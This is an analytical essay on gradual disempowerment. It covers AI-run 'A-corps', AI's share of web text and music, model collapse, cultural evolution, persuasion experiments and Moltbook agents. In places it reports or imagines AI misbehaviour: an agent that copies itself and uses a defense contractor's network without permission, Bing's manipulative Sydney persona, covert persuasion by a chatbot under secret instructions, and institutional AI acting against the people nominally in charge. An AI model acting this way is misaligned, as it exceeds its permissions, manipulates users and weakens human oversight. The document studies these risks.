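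Shareholders elect the directors and vote on mergers and other major changes, but they do not run the business. Their influence depends on how many shares they own and the voting rights attached. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Most people who own shares through a pension or investment fund leave the voting to the fund's managers, who can delegate it to others. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside advisers on American shareholder votes and use its own AI system to help instead.

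### A corporation for AI to run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI would run. To illustrate the liability problem they want to solve, they imagine a man who asks an AI to speed up his home internet. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems, and together they end up using a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

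An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its human owners would have to be identifiable. They would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and only actions taken with that certificate would legally count as the A-corp's. The manager could give other AI agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100, and anyone dealing with those agents could check their permissions in a public registry. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to work through A-corps when they take significant actions in public.

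They expect A-corps to obey the law even if the AI agents running them do not care about it. Agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp that caused harm would lose some of both in court. A-corps that gave power to unreliable agents would tend to run out of resources and close. The legal change may be smaller than it sounds, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize organizations that govern themselves through software. But the argument depends on courts being able to detect the harm and on penalties exceeding what the agents gain from it.

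A-corps might also speed up gradual disempowerment, because successful ones would accumulate wealth under AI management. Arbel and colleagues argue that automation will produce large profits anyway, and that without A-corps these may go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. People could also still vote to ban AI from critical industries or to let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

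This is a reasonable answer to the objection that A-corps would make a few people rich, but a weaker one to the worry that people would stop making decisions, because it relies on voters keeping control of governments after they have given up control of firms. Ownership may not preserve much control either. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an A-corp's AI may have different goals from its owner, who could respond by taking all the money out and closing the business. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay the AI a "salary" by letting it use some of the A-corp's assets for its own goals. The owner would then be agreeing to let part of the firm's resources serve purposes that no person had chosen.

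## Who creates culture

An AI-run company could publish novels and release songs, in addition to doing administrative work such as settling insurance claims. Until recently, publishers and record labels needed people to create what they sold, and churches and governments needed people to create their messages to the public. Kulveit and colleagues list artistic creation among the functions in which machines could outcompete people.

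### Why culture has needed people

Much of what people write, sing or film draws on what has happened to them. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn spent eight years in Soviet prisons and labor camps before he wrote *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, which described a camp in a way no official source had. People who make culture also fall ill, raise children and lose their parents, so their work deals with these things even if nobody asks them to, which is a form of implicit influence. An AI system can also write about a labor camp, but only because it has learned from what people wrote.

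The sociologist Howard Becker argued in *Art Worlds* (1982) that many people cooperate to make even a work credited to one person. His first example was the novelist Anthony Trollope, who paid a groom an extra £5 a year to wake him so that he could be at his desk by 5:30 every morning. A symphony needs instrument makers, players, someone to run the hall and an audience that knows how to listen. Shared conventions, such as standard notation and tuning, let these people work together without negotiating every detail. An artist who breaks the conventions may lose their cooperation. Few musicians of Charles Ives's time would play his music, and much of it went unperformed for decades.

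People can refuse to help produce a work that needs their cooperation. In May 1926, printers at the *Daily Mail* in London refused to print an editorial attacking a planned general strike. The government broke off talks with the unions, and the strike began. AI that can perform, edit and illustrate removes many of these chances to refuse. This would help both dissident filmmakers and propagandists who cannot find a crew.

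Scarce talent is another source of bargaining power. In June 2015 Taylor Swift said she would keep her album *1989* off Apple's new streaming service because Apple did not plan to pay musicians during customers' free trials. Apple gave in within a day. A studio guitarist whom a hundred others could replace never had such power. AI could take more from the musicians in between, whose skill gives them some bargaining power but whose names the audience doesn't know.

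### How much text and music AI makes

Estimates of how much of the web AI writes range from a tenth to a half, partly because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that by August 2026 AI had written or edited some of the text on 24% of all pages and 33% of English-only pages. Its sample was more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in the same archive a month earlier.

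Both groups used the same detection program, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages and corrected for both human text wrongly flagged as AI and AI text that the detectors missed. Bestvater and colleagues reported the pages that their detector flagged. The samples are similar but the estimates differ threefold, which is a reason to treat both as rough. The two groups agree that the share of AI text is rising and is much lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

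The share is higher among newer pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 35% of new English-language websites by mid-2025. According to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, AI wrote most of the text in about half of new English-language articles in early 2026. Graphite advises companies on search marketing, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it found low error rates for all three detectors it tested.

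Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had stopped growing by early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages has grown faster since then, by about 8 percentage points a year. Both findings could be right, because articles are only one kind of page. About four-fifths of the growth came from sites that few others link to, such as a roofing contractor's or a dog-walking service's, and these businesses may have adopted AI later than professional publishers.

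Many articles now mix human and AI writing, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Some totals for AI-generated articles include pages that a person wrote and AI polished, so they overstate how many writers AI has replaced. Even so, the totals are far below Europol's 2022 prediction that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

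### What people read and listen to

AI makes up a much smaller share of what people find or play than of new material. The table draws on Graphite's article count and its companion study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*. The figures for the French music service Deezer come from Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, and those for Apple Music come from AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*.

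| | AI's share of new material | AI's share of what people find or play |
|---|---|---|
| English-language articles | About 50% | 14% of articles ranking in Google Search |
| Tracks on Deezer | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% of streams |
| Tracks on Apple Music | Over a third | Under 0.5% of listening |

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. It found that up to 85% of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used bots to play them and collect royalties. If AI tracks make up 2% of all streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine streams of AI music make up 0.3% of the total.

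Listeners do not seem to avoid AI songs because of how they sound. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% could not tell AI songs from human ones in a blind test. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must account for part of the gap. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to AI, since listening includes decades of older hits, and new songs by unknown human musicians would do badly too.

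More people have AI music in their collections than realize it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But AI-generated tracks could still be a small share of the music people save. If just 0.84% of saved tracks were AI-generated, 57% of libraries with 100 randomly chosen tracks would contain at least one.

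In the same survey, many people seemed to care who made a song even if they could not hear the difference. About 80% wanted labels on AI music, and 54% thought it would be unacceptable for their favorite artist to make a whole track with little human involvement. These preferences could protect musicians, but only if listeners can find out how a song was made.

### Creators' incomes

AI tracks can reduce musicians' pay even if nobody listens to them. Most large streaming services pay pro rata, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains, so an artist's royalties depend on her share of all streams. If a service divides $1 million among 100 million streams, an artist with 1 million of them gets $10,000. If AI tracks add 2 million streams, she gets $9,804. If the service detects that 85% of the added streams are fraudulent and doesn't pay for them, she gets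 $9,970.

At current levels, the loss is small. A study for CISAC, an international body that represents songwriters and other creators, projected that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. Streaming royalties would fall that far only if AI tracks reached about a quarter of all paid streams.

People who work to order are at greater risk, because a client can choose AI without the audience knowing. Hui, Reshef and Zhou's *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024) compared Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to AI with those in less exposed ones, before and after new AI tools came out. Monthly earnings fell by about 5% in occupations exposed to ChatGPT and by about 9% in those exposed to image generators. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that highly rated freelancers were affected too. *AI and jobs. A review of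 theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators also earned less although their prices hardly changed, so they were evidently losing jobs rather than accepting lower pay for each one.

Almost half of the British illustrators in a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators had lost work to generative AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). Illustrators who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. In the United States, creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years. Politano's *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) compares this decline with those around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Politano thinks AI's role in the decline is very hard to prove. Film studios, for example, were also cutting back after years of heavy spending on streaming shows.

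### Whether AI makes works more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could see one story idea from GPT-4, and some could see up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Compared with stories by people who worked alone, those by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories by writers who could see one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than stories by people who worked alone. Individual writers therefore had a reason to use AI even though it reduced the variety of stories available to readers.

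Later research mostly supports this result. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative, a small improvement, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less varied, a large loss. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025), participants were asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine people who had used ChatGPT independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle."

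Two other experiments suggest that the loss depends on how people use AI. In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (2025), Wan and Kalman repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment but had the AI generate plots as ten different characters with their own backgrounds and tastes. The resulting stories were as varied as those people wrote without AI. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people a mix of earlier participants' ideas and AI ideas. Seeing many AI ideas made people's ideas more varied as a group, but not more creative.

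Variety therefore seems to fall most when many people ask similar questions and take the first answer. Using a different company's AI may not help much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

These experiments used short tasks that participants had little reason to care about. Dolezal and colleagues instead studied real websites, using 33 monthly samples up to May 2025. AI-generated or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. In months with more AI text, sites were also more alike overall. Writing style showed no significant change, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could easily have missed a moderate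 effect. AI sites may resemble one another partly because people use AI for similar purposes, such as marketing.

### When AI learns from AI

AI systems depend on human culture too, because they learn from text, images and music that people made. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues tested what happens without that supply. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. The output degraded over the generations, which they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

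Rare material disappears first. Suppose a model learns from 100 songs, of which 50 are in one popular style and the other 50 are each in a rare style of their own. It learns these proportions perfectly and generates 100 new songs at random. The chance that a particular rare style is missing from the new songs is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

About 18 of the 50 rare styles are therefore lost, and a second model trained only on the new songs cannot recover them. After ten rounds, only about eight rare styles remain, even though no model was biased toward the popular style.

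If each model also learns from the original 100 songs, no style can vanish from the training data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues worked out how much this helps in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In a simple statistical model with an initial error of e, the error after n rounds is n × e if new data replace the old. If the new data are added to the old, it is

e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

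which never exceeds 1.64e. After ten rounds the errors are 10e and 1.55e. Shumailov and colleagues also found that their language models deteriorated only slightly when they kept 10% of the human text in each round.

Filtering helps if it adds information that the model lacks. A developer can run AI-written code and discard whatever fails, so the next model learns from better code than the last one wrote on average. Poems can't be tested this way, but developers can have people choose the ones they like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) showed that repeating this kind of selection without fresh human data eventually leaves only what scores highest. Filtering can then raise quality while further reducing variety.

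Developers already train models on a lot of synthetic data, which is data generated by AI. It made up about 40% of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4 in 2024, and web pages rewritten by AI made up another 15%. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text could train models 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Much synthetic data is thus reworked human writing. The companies with the most capable models rarely publish their training mixtures, so outsiders can't tell how much new human work they still need.

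This dependence gives creators limited bargaining power. AI companies already have copies of most older works, so creators can withhold only new ones. New works have some value because an archive from 2024 contains nothing about a war or a musical style that began in 2026. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, agreed in 2024 to license its journalism to OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. But one novelist who refuses to license a book makes almost no difference to a company that has millions of others, and AI companies can also learn from what users type into their chatbots.

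### What copyright protects

In the United States, a work must have a human author to be copyrighted. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally give AI users too little control over the output to make them its authors, but that users can copyright their own selection, arrangement or alteration of it.

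Copyright rules differ in other countries. A Beijing court ruled in 2023 that a man's prompts and adjustments made him the author of an AI-generated image. British law has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988, though the government consulted in 2024 on ending this protection.

The American rule gives media companies a reason to keep people involved in works they expect to sell for years. If AI alone designed a cartoon character, copyright would not stop a rival from printing it on lunchboxes. Politano thinks this is one reason media companies say so little about how they use AI. The rule is less help to an illustrator who draws advertisements, because copying matters little when an advertisement runs for only two weeks. A company that once employed ten artists may also be able to satisfy the rule with one editor. And copyright protects particular works, not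 styles, so a client can have an AI imitate an illustrator's style without paying her.

Enforcing the rule also requires knowing who made what. Applicants to the Copyright Office must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, but the office has no reliable way to check. Detection software can miss AI text and can also flag human writing as AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after awarding the prize, because a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the organizers had not reached a conclusion when the study came out.

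## Who selects and passes on culture

People soon forget most of the songs, stories and ideas they come across. The rest last because other people adopt them and pass them on, so people influence a culture through what they repeat as well as what they create. Software now does some of this choosing and repeating.

### Culture as an evolutionary process

Cultural evolution theory treats ideas and practices somewhat as biology treats inherited traits. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the theory's mathematical form to books by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985). People do things in different ways (variation), learn from one another (transmission) and adopt some ways more than others (selection). Genes pass only from parents to children, but people also learn from friends, teachers and strangers, so a practice can spread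 even if it kills some of the people who follow it.

Suppose N people follow a practice. In each generation, each of them attracts i new followers on average, and a fraction h die because of the practice or give it up. If births otherwise balance deaths, the number of followers in the next generation is

N × (1 + i − h).

The practice spreads as long as i is larger than h. Suppose young men in a valley admire and copy those who follow a custom of avenging every insult, so i is 0.3, and feuds kill a tenth of its followers each generation, so h is 0.1. The custom then grows by 20% a generation. Once everyone in the valley follows it, nobody is left to convert, so i falls to zero and the valley loses 10% of its people each generation. If a peaceful valley next door grows by 10% a generation and both start with 1,000 people, after ten generations the first has about 350 people and the second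 about 2,600. The custom's share of the two valleys' combined population has fallen from half to 12%.

Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on human carriers has limited how harmful a culture can become, though they call the protection imperfect. In the example it is also slow, taking ten generations, or about 250 years. It fails if the peaceful valley takes up feuding too, because then no healthier group is left to expand.

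### Harmful practices that lasted

Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for most of a thousand years. *A gene–culture co-evolutionary perspective on the puzzle of human twinship* attributes its persistence, and that of female genital cutting, to frequency dependence, meaning that the payoff from a practice depends on how many others follow it. A mother who left her daughter's feet unbound could ruin the girl's chances of marriage as long as other families expected bound feet. The communities that bound feet survived, and the practice collapsed within a few decades in the early twentieth century, partly because reformers persuaded families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

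According to *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, useless medicines can also spread because they fail to cure. A patient who stays ill keeps taking the remedy, so more people see it and copy it. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* describes harmful traits in general as the downside of saving effort by learning from others. People who copy a neighbor don't have to test every plant themselves, but they also copy her mistakes.

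Competition between groups does not reliably favor what is good for people either. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a largely critical review, accepts that larger and better organized groups have displaced smaller ones throughout history, as in the colonization of the Americas. Those groups won because of their numbers and technology, and their members were not necessarily happier. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes how a preference for small families spread among Italian women, who learned it from their peers. The women had fewer descendants as a result, but many were presumably glad to have fewer children.

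Culture needs people to pass it on, but this need rules out only practices that destroy people faster than they attract new ones. Foot-binding ended because people recognized the harm and agreed to stop, and their ability to do so may be a more important protection against harmful practices than culture's need for people.

### How machines enter each step

In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that AI is changing cultural variation, transmission and selection all at once. Their best example of new variation is AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It played one move that it estimated a human would have had a 1-in-10,000 chance of making. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they improved sharply after the match. Players copied some of the program's ideas and found new moves of their own.

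*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment in which people continued to use machine-discovered strategies after the machines were gone. People rarely found these strategies on their own. The experiment had 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight members who learned from the generation before. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines.

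Recommendation software selects which few of a million videos a person sees, and video makers then produce more of whatever it promotes. On Twitter, suggestions of whom to follow mostly benefited users who were already popular.

AI summaries can reduce how much of a culture is passed on. Suppose ten friends read a long book and each remembers a random half of its details. The chance that all ten forget a particular detail is about 1 in 1,000, so together they retain nearly everything. If they all instead read the same AI summary, which leaves out half the details, the whole group loses that half. But chatbots can also preserve culture, for example by letting learners of a dying language practice conversation.

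Unlike a book, a chatbot can answer objections and adapt its teaching to one person. People influence chatbots in return, because developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings. This can produce models that tell people what they want to hear. AI systems also learn from one another's output, so an idea can pass between them with little human involvement.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarizes a more modest view from Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and two co-authors, who compare large models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, which have no goals of their own and reorganize what people have made. The comparison fits a model's summary of a text well, but it fits AlphaGo's successor less well, because that system learned Go without seeing any human games.

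### Ideas that persist without believers

If machines also win followers for a practice, the formula needs another term:

N × (1 + i − h) + m,

where m is the number of people whom machines convert in each generation. Suppose followers no longer attract anyone, so i is zero, and h is still 0.1. Without machines, the practice dies out. If machines convert 20 people each generation, it settles at 200 followers, since it then loses 20 and gains 20. Books can also revive an idea that nobody holds, but somebody has to find the book and take an interest in it.

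The usual example of an idea that survives in machines is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that appeared in early 2023. It was emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile or manipulative. Microsoft suppressed it within weeks, but by then users had posted their conversations and journalists had written about them. Those texts became training data for later models. For this reason, the writer Gwern called the persona "immortal" in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* and described Sydney-like behavior in models from other companies. The most striking case was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

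Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models write animal fables, in some cases with only the instruction "You are Sydney." One fable by a 2025 version of Claude repeated nearly identical phrases, as the original Sydney had. Milička and Bednářová gave this only as an illustration and have not yet analyzed how closely the imitations match.

The Sydney persona shows that a pattern can persist in models, but not that it can win people over. Users normally have to ask for the persona, and developers train their products not to adopt it. Sydney also became famous because people found it funny or alarming. More importantly, the case suggests that an ideology that persisted in models this way would not have to keep its followers alive. It would have to be easy for models to learn and reproduce, and developers would have to fail to remove it or choose not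 to.

### Whether people talk like chatbots

Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "meticulous," and these words soon became more common in human writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 were processed with a language model. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) leaves open whether such words are more common because people use chatbots to write or because people's own language has changed.

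Unscripted speech is a better test. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, later extended to April 2026) analyzed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation. It compared each word with a mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13.

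In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot playing a picture-guessing game consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup." After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, but a single chatbot can talk to hundreds of millions of people.

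Podcasters' use of "delve" later fell, and by early 2026 they were using it less than they would have without ChatGPT, probably because people had come to associate it with AI. OpenAI's newer models also used it less. "Boast," "meticulous" and "showcase," which attracted less attention, remained more common. People seem able to reject an influence once they notice it, but they did not notice most of this one. Word choice is also a small matter, and the study does not show that people absorb values in the same way.

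### How well AI persuades, and for how long

Chatbots are good at changing opinions when people agree to a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. About 40% of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

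*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage apparently came from the number of factual claims it could make, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

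*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that people use every day could renew its influence before it faded. The study involved 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open argument with a chatbot moved another group's attitudes by 0.36. Four in ten people in the first group never encountered the secret arguments, because their conversations offered no opening, but those who encountered them more often were no more persuaded. People in the first group were also somewhat more likely to consider the chatbot biased and less willing to go on using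 it.

This is good evidence that a company would struggle to secretly sway its users on a chosen policy by changing a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about culture, because a chatbot that never argued for anything could still affect what people consider normal, over many years and across many subjects, through the examples it gives and the questions it treats as settled.

### What AI agents did on their own network

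Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Within days, agents had founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Many observers saw this as the beginning of a machine culture.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much of the agents' activity on Moltbook was directed by people. The agents' software woke them at regular intervals, typically at least four hours apart, so irregular posting suggested that a person was prompting them. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly and the rest fell in between. None of the six episodes that attracted the most attention clearly began with an autonomous agent. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's supposed 1.5 million agents.

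Timing is an indirect measure of human involvement, and it did not match Li's other signs, such as promotional language. But after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, the agents that posted irregularly came back first, as we would expect if people were running them. Even the agents that posted regularly were not fully independent, because people wrote the files that specified each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

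Researchers disagree about whether the agents on Moltbook developed any culture of their own. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. They also posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then drifted away from the personalities their owners had given them, which looks like selection by other agents. But *Form Without Function* (2026) found that votes carried little information, that agents rarely returned one another's attention and that changes in their instructions altered their behavior overnight. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence for or against an independent machine culture, since agents with lasting memories and goals of their own might behave differently.

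### Whether people still choose

The main reason to doubt that people are losing influence over culture is that they still decide what to read, watch and pay for. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people also choose which machines to use, favoring those that are cheap, useful or easy to use. If a chatbot annoys users or pushes opinions on them, they can switch to another. On this view, AI gives people more to choose from, as printing did, and they still judge what is good.

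Culture also shapes the preferences by which people choose. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of individual freedom, which many modern Westerners consider central to a good life but many earlier cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. A child who learns from a chatbot what makes a good story or a good friend will later choose stories and friends partly by that standard. Her satisfaction with those choices would therefore not show whether the chatbot had served her well.

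Parents, priests and advertisers have long shaped other people's preferences, but they disagreed with one another, and most had to live in the culture they helped to create. A few companies' models could give hundreds of millions of children similar standards, and the models would not bear the consequences if those standards made people unhappy. The danger is therefore greatest if children have few other sources to learn from. Testing this would require comparing people who grew up with different chatbots, or with none, whereas the persuasion experiments followed adults for ten months at most.

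## How changes in the economy, the state and culture affect one another

People who lose influence in one part of society often try to recover it through another. Workers who cannot win higher pay may vote for higher taxes on profits, and voters whom the government ignores may boycott the companies that support it. The fifth claim of the gradual disempowerment thesis is that this may stop working, because losing influence over the economy, the state or culture tends to reduce people's influence over the other two.

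*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the main links. Those with economic power fund political campaigns and control media platforms. Regulation determines which industries make money. Popular beliefs affect what people buy and which laws politicians can pass. Suppose a freight company replaces its drivers with AI. It spends some of the savings on lobbying against an automation tax and some on advertisements that present driverless trucks as progress. If lawmakers drop the tax, the company can afford to automate faster and has more to spend on the next campaign, while the drivers' union has fewer members and less money to oppose it.

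### Repairing incomes through the state

Redistribution can replace lost wages, but it makes people more dependent on the government that pays them. People who live on state payments cost the government money and have no work to withhold. They can still vote and protest, so their income depends on how much voting and protest still influence the government. This is burden shifting, in which people rely on one institution to make up for what they have lost in another.

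Kulveit raised this problem in the discussion of Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson, a co-author of "AI-enabled coups," had suggested that people could live on investments or on taxes paid by AI. Kulveit replied that both depend on a state that enforces property rights and collects taxes. Davidson asked how this would differ from today, when property already depends on the state. One answer was that a person who loses her savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might.

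People who owned shares would at least not have to win a new payment every year, but they would first have to be able to buy the shares. At the time of the exchange, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since gone public, in November 2026. A public listing helps people who have money to invest.

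### How strong the correction has to be

Losses can also provoke a response that limits them. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let L be the economic influence that people have lost, in points out of 100, and R the amount they win back through politics in one period, for instance through new labor laws. Suppose that

next L = 1.2 × L − R

next R = c × L.

The first equation contains the reinforcing feedback. Owners use their gains to buy policies that bring further gains, so the loss grows by 20% per period if nobody resists. The second equation contains the corrective feedback. The more people lose, the more they vote, strike and protest, and c measures how much they win back by doing so. Their response takes effect one period late because laws take time to pass. The table starts with L at 10 and R at 0.

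| Strength of correction (c) | Loss after 5 periods | Loss after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.3 at first, then falling by a tenth each period | 9 | 11 |

The technology and the initial loss are the same in every row. If c is below 0.2, the loss keeps growing, and if c stays above 0.2, people recover.

In the last row, c declines, as it might if money gradually bought control of the press or weakened unions. The loss rises at first, shrinks until the sixth period, and then grows again, reaching about 40 by the twentieth. An observer in the sixth period might conclude that democracy was coping, so early success is weak evidence that correction will last. A better test is whether people are keeping the means of correction, such as independent courts, competitive elections and unions that can still strike.

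Sahoo expects these means to decay. In his account, AI systems that compete for attention make officials respond to visible crises and neglect slow problems. Money and experts move to emergency work until institutions have no one left who could challenge an AI's recommendations. In his simulation, this takes 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 years with standard ones, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. This result comes from a model in which losing expertise makes it harder to rebuild, not from observing real institutions. It shows that safeguards can fail if the people who operate them lose their skills, but the dates deserve little weight.

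### Whether the owners of obedient AI would lose control

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers and users did not intend, or leave a few people with power over everyone else. He accepts that most people could lose their wages and political influence, but argues that the machines would still have owners, who could ask AI to invest their money and tell them truthfully where events were heading. AI systems that earned wages would not necessarily come to rival these owners in wealth, since developers could keep making copies until wages barely covered the cost of computing. AI might produce most films and songs, but people with money would still decide which ones sold.

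Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would lose control without noticing. If honest AI advisers warned them, they could agree to change course, and each would have a reason to keep the agreement because they would deal with one another repeatedly. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

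Kulveit answered that an AI can do what its developer wants without serving the person nominally in charge of it. He expects institutions' AI systems to serve the institutions. If the American government's AI served the state as a whole, officials would end up approving decisions they no longer made. If it served the president personally, the country would be changing from a republic into a dictatorship. He expects citizens and the rest of the state would fight this.

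A company might instruct its AI to protect the firm's long-term value. If the chief executive then wanted to slow down automation to save jobs, the AI, following that instruction, could advise the board that she was putting profits at risk. Davidson asked why people in her position would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. They might not be allowed to. The rules that stop a chief executive from using company money for herself, or a president from using the tax agency against personal enemies, would probably also stop them from reprogramming an institution's AI on their own. These are good rules, but they mean that many people would have to agree before the AI could be corrected.

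Davidson also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its citizens. It might, if its developers trained it to. But an agency's working targets are often narrower than its official purpose. Australia's Robodebt software served its department's goal of recovering money, while the department's official purpose was to support people in need.

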